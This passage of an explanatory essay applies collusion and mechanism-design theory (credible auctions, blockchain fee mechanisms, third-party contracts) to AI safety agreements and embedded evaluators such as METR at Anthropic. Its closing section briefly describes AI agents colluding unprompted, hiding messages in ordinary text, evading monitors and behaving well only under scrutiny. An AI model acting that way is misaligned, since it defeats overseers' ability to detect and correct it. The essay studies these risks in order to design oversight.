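Developers could try to win over the mechanism's operator, who collects the reports and applies the rules, as well as the officials who bargain for the public. In the models so far, the operator has always followed the rules. But an operator may gain by breaking them, alone or with some of the participants.

### Credible mechanisms

The winner of a second-price auction often must trust the auctioneer to report the second-highest bid, because only she sees every bid. If the two highest bids are $100 and $60, she can invent a bid of $99 and charge the winner that amount. He cannot detect this, because someone else might really have bid $99. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, cite an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

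Akbarpour and Li study an operator who communicates privately with each participant. They call a deviation from the rules *safe* when each participant could have seen the same thing if the operator had followed the rules and the others' types had been different. A mechanism is *credible* if no safe deviation gives the operator more on average than following the rules.

The pivot mechanism fails this test if the operator keeps the payments. In the earlier example, where the public paid 20 to avoid a loss of 50, the operator could tell the public that the developers' reports totalled 49 and charge it 49 instead. The developers would not notice, because the release is blocked and they pay nothing either way.

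An operator can also cheat by changing what she tells people while she runs the mechanism. For example, a middleman who passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10% commission can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference.

Two common auctions are credible. In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid, so the auctioneer has nothing to exaggerate, but bidders have a reason to bid less than their true value. In an ascending auction, bidders can stay in until the price reaches their value. The auctioneer can invent rival bids, but each one risks driving away a real bidder, and with the right minimum price this risk outweighs the gain. Its drawback is that it takes many rounds.

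Akbarpour and Li prove that if only the winner pays, no revenue-maximising auction can take a single round of sealed bids, make honest bidding a dominant strategy and be credible at the same time. They assume that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same suitably regular distribution.

First-price auctions lose their credibility if the seller also has private information, as Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*. In their example, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. She earns the most by accepting bids of 1 or 5/3 if her cost is 0, but only bids of 2 if it is 0.7. Suppose her cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3. She can pretend to the second bidder that her cost is 0.7 and demand 2. He agrees half the time, and otherwise she accepts the first offer, so she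 gets 1.83 on average instead of 1.67.

An ascending auction remains credible in this setting. The seller can always return to the first bidder and ask for more, so she does better by letting the two bidders compete than by bluffing. She could also make the first-price auction credible by publicly announcing her minimum price before she collects bids.

A public announcement does not stop the seller from making a deal with one bidder beforehand. Suppose her cost is 0, and she secretly offers the first bidder a choice between bidding 1 and bidding 1.48. If he bids 1, the auction goes ahead as usual. If he bids 1.48, she announces a minimum of 2 and, if the second bidder does not meet it, sells to the first for 1.48.

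A first bidder who values the item at 2 would gain at most 0.25 on average in the usual auction, but gains 0.52 × 1/2 = 0.26 from the deal. The seller's average revenue from such a bidder rises from 1.67 to 1.74. The excluded second bidder bears the cost. If he also values the item at 2, he must pay the full 2, when he should have had an even chance of getting it for 5/3. Banchio and colleagues find that the best ascending auction also resists such deals, at least when the seller can approach only one bidder and does so before anyone bids.

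### Auctions for space on a blockchain

Researchers have studied collusion with the operator most precisely on blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ethereum. Each block added to the ledger has room for a limited number of transactions, and users bid for the space. A *miner* chooses which bids to include in the block. Software that the whole network runs then determines which of those bids to confirm, what each user pays and how much of the money the miner receives. It can also destroy, or "burn", some of the money.

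A miner therefore cannot misstate the price, but it can leave out bids and add fake ones. It can also make enforceable deals with users through smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that make payments automatically. Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, set out three requirements for a good mechanism:

- Honest bidding is a dominant strategy for every user, provided the miner follows the rules.
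- The miner cannot gain by leaving out bids or adding fake ones.
- No coalition of the miner and up to *c* users can increase its total payoff by breaking the rules.

A second-price auction meets only the first requirement. Suppose a block holds three bids, and the two highest bidders get their transactions confirmed and pay the miner the third-highest bid. With bids of 10, 8 and 5, the miner receives 5 + 5 = 10. By adding a fake bid of 7, the miner could receive 14. It could also ask the third user to bid 7 instead of 5 and split the extra 4 with them.

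### Why no useful mechanism meets all three

Chung and Shi prove that if block space is limited, any mechanism that meets the first requirement and resists side contracts between the miner and a single user never confirms a transaction. This is true even if the mechanism can randomize and burn money. The proof has two steps and is easiest to follow without randomness.

The first step shows that the miner cannot earn anything. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, each user must face a threshold price that does not depend on their own bid. Suppose Anna's threshold is 6. All bids above 6 have the same result for her, so if some of them earned the miner more than others, she and the miner could agree on the one that earned the miner the most. The miner's revenue must therefore be the same for every bid above 6 and, by the same argument, for every bid below 6.

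The revenue also cannot jump at 6. Suppose the miner earned 2 more when Anna's transaction got in. If she valued the space at 5, she could bid above 6, losing 1 while the miner gained 2. Suppose instead the miner earned 2 more when her transaction stayed out. If she valued the space at 7, she could bid below 6, giving up 1 while the miner gained 2. Anna's bid therefore cannot affect the miner's revenue, and neither can anyone else's. The miner must always earn nothing, because that is what it would earn if everyone bid zero.

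The second step uses the limit on block space. A miner that earns no revenue can favour one user over another without losing money. Suppose a block has room for one transaction, and the mechanism would confirm a bid of 8 if it were the only bid. Ben and Carl each value the space at 9, so at least one of them must miss out. If Ben does, the miner can drop Carl's bid and have Ben bid 8. Nobody pays more than they bid, so Ben gains at least 1, while the miner is no worse off.

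The second step fails if blocks never fill up. In that case, a fixed price that the software burns in full meets all three requirements for coalitions of any size. If the price is 6 and a user values the space at 5, the user and the miner would have to burn 6 to gain 5. Ethereum's fee system works roughly like this when blocks have room for everyone.

### Making fake bids costly

Chung and Shi doubt one assumption behind their theorem, that a fake bid costs nothing if it fails. Bitcoin users cannot withdraw a posted bid, so a fake one may end up in a later block and cost its owner the full amount.

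They design a mechanism that relies on this cost. Suppose a block holds four bids, and the two highest bidders pay the third-highest bid. The miner receives the sum of the third- and fourth-highest bids, and the software burns the rest. With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 3, the two users pay 10 in total, of which the miner gets 8. A fake bid of 7 would push out the bid of 3 and raise the miner's revenue to 7 + 5 = 12. But this gain of 4 is less than the 7 that the fake bid could cost later.

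If fake bids usually cost less than their full amount, the mechanism must confirm fewer transactions to stay safe. As the cost approaches zero, so does the number of confirmed transactions.

Other researchers have looked for gaps in the impossibility results and found few. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (2025) summarises work on deals that include the miner and all the users. One open possibility is a randomised mechanism whose random choices the colluders cannot see, but it would not always confirm the most valuable transactions. The paper also suggests dropping the first requirement, since many users already rely on software to choose their bids.

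### Colluders who do not trust each other

The impossibility theorem assumes that colluders can always share what they gain. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) drops this assumption. Suppose the price is 10 and a user values the space at 5. The user could pay 10 and secretly get 6 back from the miner, so the user would gain 1 and the miner would keep 4. But a user who values the space at 20 could then claim to value it at 5, and the miner would keep 4 from that user instead of 10.

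Ferreira and colleagues therefore consider only side contracts under which the members have no reason to lie to each other and each gains on average. For example, the miner could give everyone a refund of 5. Nobody would need to lie to get it, but the miner would gain only if the lower price attracted enough additional users.

They work out the case of one user and one space. Suppose the user's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the miner keeps the whole price. At a price of 80, the user buys a fifth of the time, and the miner earns 16 on average. A secret refund of 30 would lower the price to 50 and raise the miner's average to 25, so both sides want the deal. At an official price of 40, the miner earns 24 on average. Cutting the price to 30 would reduce that to 21, so the miner would refuse, and the user would refuse any increase.

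A fixed price therefore resists collusion if it is no higher than the price a monopolist would choose, which is 50 here. For some less regular distributions of values, certain lower prices are also vulnerable. The miner can now earn money from fees, which was impossible under Chung and Shi's stricter requirement.

This result depends on more than distrust. Ferreira and colleagues find that if side contracts had to be honest but did not have to benefit each member, the only safe mechanism would again be a fixed price that is burned in full. The result also fits less well when a miner sends its own transactions, because the miner is in effect colluding with itself and distrust does not constrain it.

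*Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) makes a similar distinction for blocks with many users. A fixed price based on prior knowledge of demand can fail against colluders who trust each other, but it resists those who do not.

### Allowing deals that harm nobody

*Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (Zhang, Park and Wu, 2026) relaxes the third requirement differently, by letting coalitions profit, but not at the expense of honest participants. A mechanism is *rational-harm proof* if nobody can make an honest participant worse off without also becoming worse off themselves.

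A mechanism can be incentive compatible in the ordinary sense and still let one bidder harm an honest one. In a second-price auction with bids of $100 and $60, the lower bidder could bid $99 instead. He would still lose and pay nothing, but the winner would pay $39 more. A first-price auction does protect honest bidders from this harm, but only because an honest winner pays the item's full value and so has no gain to lose.

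Even this weaker protection is hard to provide when a single miner assembles the block. Zhang and colleagues prove that no mechanism can at once make users truthful, keep the miner honest, give the miner some revenue, and protect honest participants from a coalition of the miner and one user. A mechanism can achieve any three of these.

The main obstacle is the miner's power to leave out bids. Suppose a block has one space at a fixed price of 6, and the rules give it to the higher of two bidders, who value it at 10 and 8. The miner can drop the bid of 10 and include the bid of 8. The lower bidder then gains 2, the higher bidder loses 4, and the miner earns the same either way.

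### A corruptible third party

The outlook is better if someone honest applies the rules and the corruptible party only receives money. *Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) considers an architect and a builder who each know what the other contributed to a building, though no outsider can tell. They could report the contributions to a judge, who would adjust their pay accordingly, but to keep them honest there must be a penalty when their reports disagree. They cannot credibly threaten to demolish the building, because both would rather renegotiate. They could instead agree that each will pay a fine to a third party.

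Economists had often dismissed this solution because the third party might bribe the builder to contradict the architect. If the builder and the architect must each pay the third party 100 when their reports disagree, the third party collects 200 and could pay the builder 150.

Baliga and Sjöström design a contract that makes this bribe hard to enforce. The judge hears the reports and transfers the money in secret. The judge always publicly orders that no trade take place, so the order reveals nothing about the reports. The architect and the builder then negotiate the best trade themselves.

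The builder and the third party need a second judge to enforce their side contract, but this judge cannot see what the builder reported or whether anyone paid a fine. The third party can deny having received the money. The second judge can question them both, but past payments do not change what either wants now. So whatever the side contract says, there is an equilibrium in which their answers reveal nothing and the bribe does not depend on the builder's report. A builder who expects this tells the truth, because lying would cost him a fine of 100 and would not change the bribe.

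The other case is a team of two workers whose total output is public but whose individual efforts are not. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that the workers will make the efficient effort if a third party takes all the output whenever it falls short of a target. But this gives the third party a reason to pay one worker to slack. Because output is public, the third party and that worker can enforce their deal, so adding a third party doesn't help without further changes.

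Baliga and Sjöström solve this by letting the third party secretly accuse a worker when output misses the target. The accused worker pays a large fine, which the third party and the other worker share. A worker who accepts a bribe to slack must therefore expect the third party to take the output and then accuse him.

In both cases, there is an equilibrium in which no side contract forms and the outcome is efficient. Baliga and Sjöström also show how to extend the contract so that no inefficient equilibrium remains. But they assume that the judge can impose very large fines and, in the first case, that the architect and the builder know everything relevant about each other's work. Their result also depends on the colluders needing a judge to enforce their side contract. A builder and a third party who work together regularly could keep their promises without one, to protect that relationship.

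### What drives the difference

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the third party cannot interfere with the reports because an honest judge, which could be a computer program, handles them. A miner, by contrast, is corruptible and also decides which bids count.

The colluders' information also differs. A blockchain publishes bids and payments, so a smart contract can reward a user for changing a bid, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's side contracts fail because the corresponding facts are secret. Baliga and Sjöström assume that colluders have no better means of enforcement than the original contract, while Chung and Shi assume that a coalition can share any gain. The available penalties differ too, because blockchain users never pay more than they bid.

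Making everything public is not always the best protection. If all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same time, the auctioneer could no longer invent a second-highest bid, but colluding bidders could check that each had bid as promised.

### Cryptographic operators

Cryptography can reduce the operator's power. In a *deferred-revelation auction*, each bidder posts a deposit and publishes a sealed commitment to a bid, then opens the commitment only after everyone has committed. The seller can still plant fake bids, but she must choose them before she sees the real ones, and she forfeits a deposit for each one she declines to open. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Ferreira and Weinberg showed that such an auction can be credible, make honesty a dominant strategy and maximise revenue, if bidders' values follow a suitable distribution. Akbarpour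 and Li's impossibility result does not apply because the auction needs more than one round and a public channel that the seller cannot censor.

*Multi-party computation* replaces the operator with a committee whose computers jointly calculate the outcome as if one honest party had done so. If fewer than half the members are corrupt, the corrupt members cannot leave out bids, change the result or prevent the others from receiving it.

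With such a committee of miners, Zhang and colleagues can meet all four goals that conflict when there is a single miner. Their mechanism sets a fixed price, and if too many users are willing to pay it, it picks among them at random. The miners share a fixed amount if at least one transaction gets in, and the software burns the rest. Without the random choice, a mechanism that makes users truthful and protects them from one another must confirm nothing whenever there are more bids than spaces.

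The committee needs a way to record every bid without censorship, and a source of random numbers that nobody can influence and that is used only after the list of bids is final. These simpler tools are enough because the committee does not need to keep bids secret.

The mechanism protects honest users, but participants can still make profitable deals outside the protocol. Suppose the price is 10, five miners share 10 if any transaction gets in, and the only user values the space at 9. The user should stay out, but can make a deal with two of the miners and buy the space anyway. The user loses 1 and the two miners receive 4 between them, so the three of them gain 3 in total. The other three miners also benefit. If another user had already been willing to pay, the miners would have received their 10 anyway, and the deal could only have lost money.

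A mechanism that prevented such deals entirely would be of little use. *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2023) shows that if a mechanism gives users reason to bid truthfully and resists coalitions containing two or more users, it must leave users with no gain, even when a committee runs it and block space is limited.

A cryptographic protocol guarantees that the outcome follows correctly from the messages it receives. Like an honest judge or an AI mediator, it cannot control how participants choose those messages or what they pay one another elsewhere. Even a perfect protocol would add up Anna and Ben's false reports and approve the town's bridge.

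## AI safety agreements tested against the theory's conditions

Good cryptography can keep an operator honest, but somebody still has to write rules under which the developers prefer to keep their tests. The results so far point to a combination: charge the two developers for the public's loss, and give inspectors a reason to report anyone who drops the tests. The developers would then keep 6 by holding and nothing by dropping their tests, so a harmful side contract would gain them nothing, however well they could enforce it. The case for such an agreement rests on five premises:

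1. Someone committed to the public's interest designs the agreement.
2. The developers can pay for the harm they cause.
3. The agreement covers every action that matters.
4. The inspectors have hard evidence, and buying their silence would cost more than the parties could gain from it.
5. The parties cannot collude before they join.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows. A designer who cares about the public sets the charge equal to the public's loss. Developers then do best by holding, provided they can pay the charge and cannot escape it through an action the agreement doesn't cover or an inspector who stays silent. If they cannot plan a boycott, they join, because each expects a payoff of only 1 from the race.

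### A designer who cares about the public

Governments fit the first premise only roughly. Officials also care about tax revenue, elections and keeping up with rival states, and they may depend on the developers for advice. A designer who cared only about the industry would help the developers agree on (H,H).

The argument can still hold, however, when the designer is quite biased. Suppose she adds everyone's payoffs but counts each unit of the public's loss as a fraction *λ* of a unit. To her, (C,C) is worth 6 and (H,H) is worth 10 − 10*λ*, so she prefers (C,C) as long as *λ* is above 0.4. Bribery is harder to deal with. The developers gain 4 together by dropping the tests, so they can profitably bribe any official who would personally lose less than 4 by allowing it. If five officials must all agree and each wants more than 1, the bribes would total more than 5, which exceeds the developers'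 gain.

In 2026, AI developers wrote many of the rules for their own outside supervision. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including that the company should get time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists the qualities it looks for in evaluators, such as expertise and financial independence.

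A developer may write good rules because it fears regulation, values its reputation or shares the public's worries. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody forced OpenAI to let outsiders in. But a developer that writes its own rules can rewrite them when they become expensive.

### Harms larger than a developer's assets

The second premise fails for the harms people fear most. When a rare disaster would cost the public far more than a developer owns, the risk of losing everything may not deter the developer, and nobody could collect a larger fine.

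The principal can instead penalise developers for dropping the tests, without waiting for a disaster. Suppose each developer deposits a bond of 20 before it starts work and loses it if an inspector proves that it dropped its tests. Each developer gains 2 from the harmful deal, so the bond deters both if inspectors find proof more than 10% of the time. With a bond of 100, a chance of just over 2% would be enough. The principal can also still collect the bond if a developer goes bankrupt or moves its other assets abroad.

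Bonds have drawbacks. If a developer could earn 10% on its money elsewhere, a bond of 20 that pays no interest costs it 2. Its payoff from holding then falls from 3 to 1, no better than the race, so the principal should pay interest. A large bond also shuts out newcomers who cannot raise the money, which may suit the established developers. And if the holder of the bonds can keep whatever developers forfeit, it has a reason to invent violations, so someone else should decide whether a violation occurred.

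Another substitute is to withhold permission to release a system until it has passed its tests. A developer that drops the tests then loses the release, so the threat works even if the developer has no money. But the authority must judge for itself which releases are worthwhile. Under a charge, developers who would each gain 9 by dropping the tests could do so and compensate the public. That flexibility is of little use if the harm is beyond compensation, and permission is then the better tool. However, developers then have a reason to bribe the official who grants permission, and a release permit does not prevent harm that happens before release.

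### Actions the agreement leaves out

AI systems can do harm before they are released. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied the risks from AI agents used inside four developers. Suppose our agreement requires tests before release but ignores such internal use. Both developers hold their releases but use untested systems in their own research, which earns each of them another 1.5 and lowers the public's payoff by 8. Together they now have 9 instead of 6, and they owe nothing because neither has broken the agreement. The public is worse off than in the race.

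A charge for harm covers every action without a list of forbidden conduct, but it works only when someone can trace the harm and the developer can pay for it. Bonds and permits avoid the problem of payment, but they need a list of what developers must do, and they fail when that list is incomplete. The remedies for the second and third premises therefore conflict. A general duty to take reasonable care would fill gaps in the list, but inspectors would then have to judge what is reasonable, and their evidence would be harder to verify.

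Agreements can also leave gaps at their thresholds. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the danger that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The measurements are open to disagreement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. If a penalty began at exactly 2, a developer would have a strong reason to choose the lower of two defensible estimates. If the charge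 instead rose gradually with the speedup, choosing 1.97 over 2.03 would make little difference.

### Inspectors whom the developers choose

The fourth premise is the easiest to compare with current practice. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It had already engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these agreements. The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to work with what Anthropic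 calls "independent external auditors or evaluators."

| Supervisor | Who chooses it | Who pays it | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR took no fee for its autumn assessment | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No standards yet |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Non-public information, and all results on models it uses only internally |
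| Auditors under the Accord | Unspecified in Anthropic's summary | Unspecified | Unspecified |

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Their access also let them compare the private risk report with the public one and tell readers that the two differed.

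Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the full report and accepted that withholding this information makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

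Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. Preventing that serves the public as well as Anthropic, because faster rivals make the race worse. But redaction turns hard evidence into soft evidence, because everyone except METR, which saw the records, has to rely on METR's account of them.

METR's right to disclose that Anthropic removed something is of limited use, because careful developers may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets. If half of all developers are careless and always redact, and 90% of careful developers also redact, a redacted report should raise a reader's estimate that the developer is careless from 50% to only about 53%. The right is more useful if the evaluator can also judge the redactions.

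*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise, in its October terms, that it cannot veto publication and that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of models. They are narrower than the right that Anthropic had over the autumn assessment, which began before it announced these terms. But they can still hide a great deal, because the design of models may be important evidence in a safety assessment.

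Heavy redaction can be avoided. After its exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year, METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

OpenAI's terms restrict assessors more tightly. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may be able to act on this hard evidence, but it oversees the company and does not represent the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their access.

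OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay lets the company fix a dangerous flaw before attackers learn of it, but postpones any pressure on the company to stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of that promise, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

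The Accord's promise is even vaguer, at least in Anthropic's summary. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its assessor programme as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord. If such a programme is enough, a company can satisfy the Accord with supervisors it picked, on terms it approved.

The premise also concerns what an inspector would lose by staying silent. METR has no fee to protect, but it needs access, which Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them, as METR acknowledges, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's threshold, which is some evidence against this view. It is weaker evidence of how METR would fare after a finding that threatened the company, because White broadly accepts the conclusions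 of the autumn assessment.

Accenture has more business at stake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation over five years. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

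A common fund would bring the arrangement closer to the Gujarat experiment, where auditors were also assigned at random and had their work rechecked. Rechecking an evaluation at Anthropic would require a second evaluator with METR's level of access, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

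Even an honest inspector achieves little if an adverse report has no consequences. The terms that Transluce describes include a procedure for disputes over access and redactions, but no penalty if assessors find that OpenAI has neglected its tests. Without a fine, our two developers would keep the 10 from (H,H) after the inspector reported them, minus any losses caused by customers, investors or lawmakers.

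### Deals made before joining

The fifth premise is doubtful for developers who already meet and negotiate. They could agree to stay out and drop their tests, which leaves each of them 2 better off than joining. A law that binds them without their consent removes this option, but only where the law applies. States negotiating a treaty are not subject to any such law.

A principal without that power can offer members something worth more than 2 to each developer, such as advanced chips or government contracts, so that joining is worth more to them than the boycott. This works only if the developers cannot get the same thing elsewhere. A state could act as the principal for its own companies, but the largest states may be hard to attract as members because they control much of what others could offer them.

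Developers may also try to shape a law before it passes. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, as White mentions. Such a limit could protect the public, but it could also protect a leading developer from rivals trying to catch up. This possible advantage is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic decide the details, though not to reject the proposal.

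The boycott can fail because, once both developers have stayed out, each would rather race while the other drops its tests and get 6 instead of 5. If nothing holds them to their plan, both race and get 1 each, so they would have done better to join. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that the developers cannot *enforce* a deal before joining. A court is unlikely to enforce a secret pact to drop safety tests, but repeated dealings might, and AI could provide another means of enforcement.

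### Delegates that read one another's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player leaves its decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose both developers submit a program that holds if the other program is identical and races otherwise. Both then hold and get 3. A developer that submits any other program gets at most 1, because its rival races. Neither gains by changing its program, so (C,C) becomes an equilibrium without a court, a fine or any future dealings.

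If the developers replace "hold" with "drop the tests", the same reasoning makes (H,H) an equilibrium and gives each of them 5. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, that amount is 1. As with binding contracts, the developers can choose either deal, and they prefer the harmful one.

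Requiring identical programs is fragile, because an extra space in the code would start a race. Caspar Oesterheld suggested a more robust design in 2019. In a version adapted to the developers, the program holds unconditionally 5% of the time. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but the chain has a 5% chance of ending at every step, so it ends after about 20 steps on average and both programs hold. A program that always races against this design gets 4 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of only 1.15.

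Reading code can also help colluders with private information. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton give conditions under which agents can reach efficient agreements without a mediator if they can commit to share what they know only with agents that have made a suitable commitment in return. An AI developer could use this to show a rival its costs without being exploited. But some of the earlier mechanisms protect the principal because colluders must pay one another information rents. Conditional disclosure could remove those rents, though it would not weaken the charge for public harm.

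For now, a delegate's code gives a rival limited assurance. If a manager can cancel a safety test by hand, the delegate's promise to run it means little. A rival also can't check a modern AI model line by line as it could a short program, so reading the model may not reveal what it will do.

Code can also expose a side contract, because a program that drops the tests whenever its rival does is hard evidence of the deal if an honest inspector can read it too. A government could require developers to submit their delegates' code for approval, and could reject any program that coordinates on dropping tests. The developers could then use the approved system to enforce (C,C) but not (H,H), provided they had no other system and could not win over the official who approves the programs.

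### Who benefits from cheaper monitoring

AI may also make it easier to check whether people are keeping their promises. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a confidential AI auditor that two organisations hire together. They agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor then examines one organisation's private records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It gives both organisations its answers and an assessment of how good its access was, then deletes the data.

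Such an auditor might reduce the conflict between secrecy and verification at Anthropic. It could tell a parliamentary committee whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing anything useful to a rival. Forethought considers this one of the harder tools to build because it must be very reliable. A determined organisation could feed the auditor false records, so Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect when their surroundings are fake.

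But two developers who had agreed to drop their tests could hire the same auditor to confirm that both had done so, and its discretion would then protect them from the public. The cheap AI arbitrators that Forethought imagines, which would settle disputes and release money from escrow automatically, have the same double use. An arbitrator could collect the private penalty above 1 needed to keep a developer to (H,H).

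Forethought acknowledges that coordination tools could help AI companies collude against the rest of society, or help a small group plot a coup. It still favours developing some of them because it thinks that without better coordination, competition will push developers to race, and society may not get through the arrival of powerful AI safely. It also expects someone to build these tools anyway, and hopes the public can use them to organise against abuse. It therefore wants to advance the versions that favour defence, although it has not yet seen a convincing analysis of which versions those are.

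The developers' game suggests testing whether a tool gives excluded parties any new power. Confidential monitoring helps willing parties check each other, while what Forethought calls structured transparency helps citizens check an institution. AI systems compare the institution's public claims with its internal records and alert an oversight body to inconsistencies, without giving people access to everything. Such a system might have flagged the difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports without waiting for METR.

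Coalitions could get better tools for making and enforcing deals before outsiders get better tools for detecting those deals. Forethought expects companies to pay for faster negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking because these have obvious commercial value. It thinks monitoring and transparency tools are more likely to need money from charities or governments, since they require large investments and their benefits are spread widely.

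### Measures against collusion among AI agents

AI agents that act for different developers may also collude without being told to. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, sort measures against human collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. They propose versions of each for AI agents, but most of these appear untested in practice.

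The clearest results they cite come from simulations of two measures. Chica and colleagues found that pricing agents trained by trial and error learned to keep prices high. When the researchers penalised any agent whose price exceeded the market average, collusion fell sharply and approached zero as the penalty grew. Keppo and colleagues found that agents built on large language models colluded less when there were more of them and when they used different algorithms.

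Neither result transfers easily to a safety agreement. Chica and colleagues wrote the penalty into the agents' own learning rule, which a regulator normally cannot do, and they had a visible price to base it on. An agreement also cannot include many leading developers if only a few exist, but it could require their agents to run on different underlying models.

Leniency programmes have exposed human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined the other members 2.93 billion. Suppose that after our two developers drop their tests, the first to confess receives a reward *w* and the other pays a fine of 5. The informer gets 5 + *w*, so each wants to confess first, and the pair gets 5 + *w* in total. If *w* is less than 1, they would have done better to keep the tests and share 6. A reward above 1 is too large,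 because they could profit by dropping the tests and taking turns to confess. Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents might learn to do this.

Leniency also works only if the parties cannot rule out confession beforehand. Agents that can read each other's code can rule it out, because each can refuse to deal with a partner whose program would confess.

Excluding an agent from a platform may also fail, because its developer can copy, retrain or restart it at almost no cost and bring it back under a new name. Idowu and colleagues point out that there is no accepted rule for when a modified agent counts as a new one. A principal could avoid the question by holding developers responsible for whatever their agents do, but she might then punish a developer for coordination that it neither planned nor noticed.

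Monitoring should be easier with AI agents than with people, since developers can record every message and action. But agents trained on similar data may behave alike without any agreement, and some can hide messages in ordinary text. Agents may also learn to avoid whatever pattern the monitor looks for. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest adding random audits to keep agents from behaving well only when they expect scrutiny.

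Some other proposals would prevent agents from communicating freely, seeing each other's actions or dealing repeatedly with the same partners. These restrictions hinder a pact to keep safety tests as much as a pact to drop them. An outside inspector can reduce this problem by verifying the tests, so that the agents do not have to watch one another.
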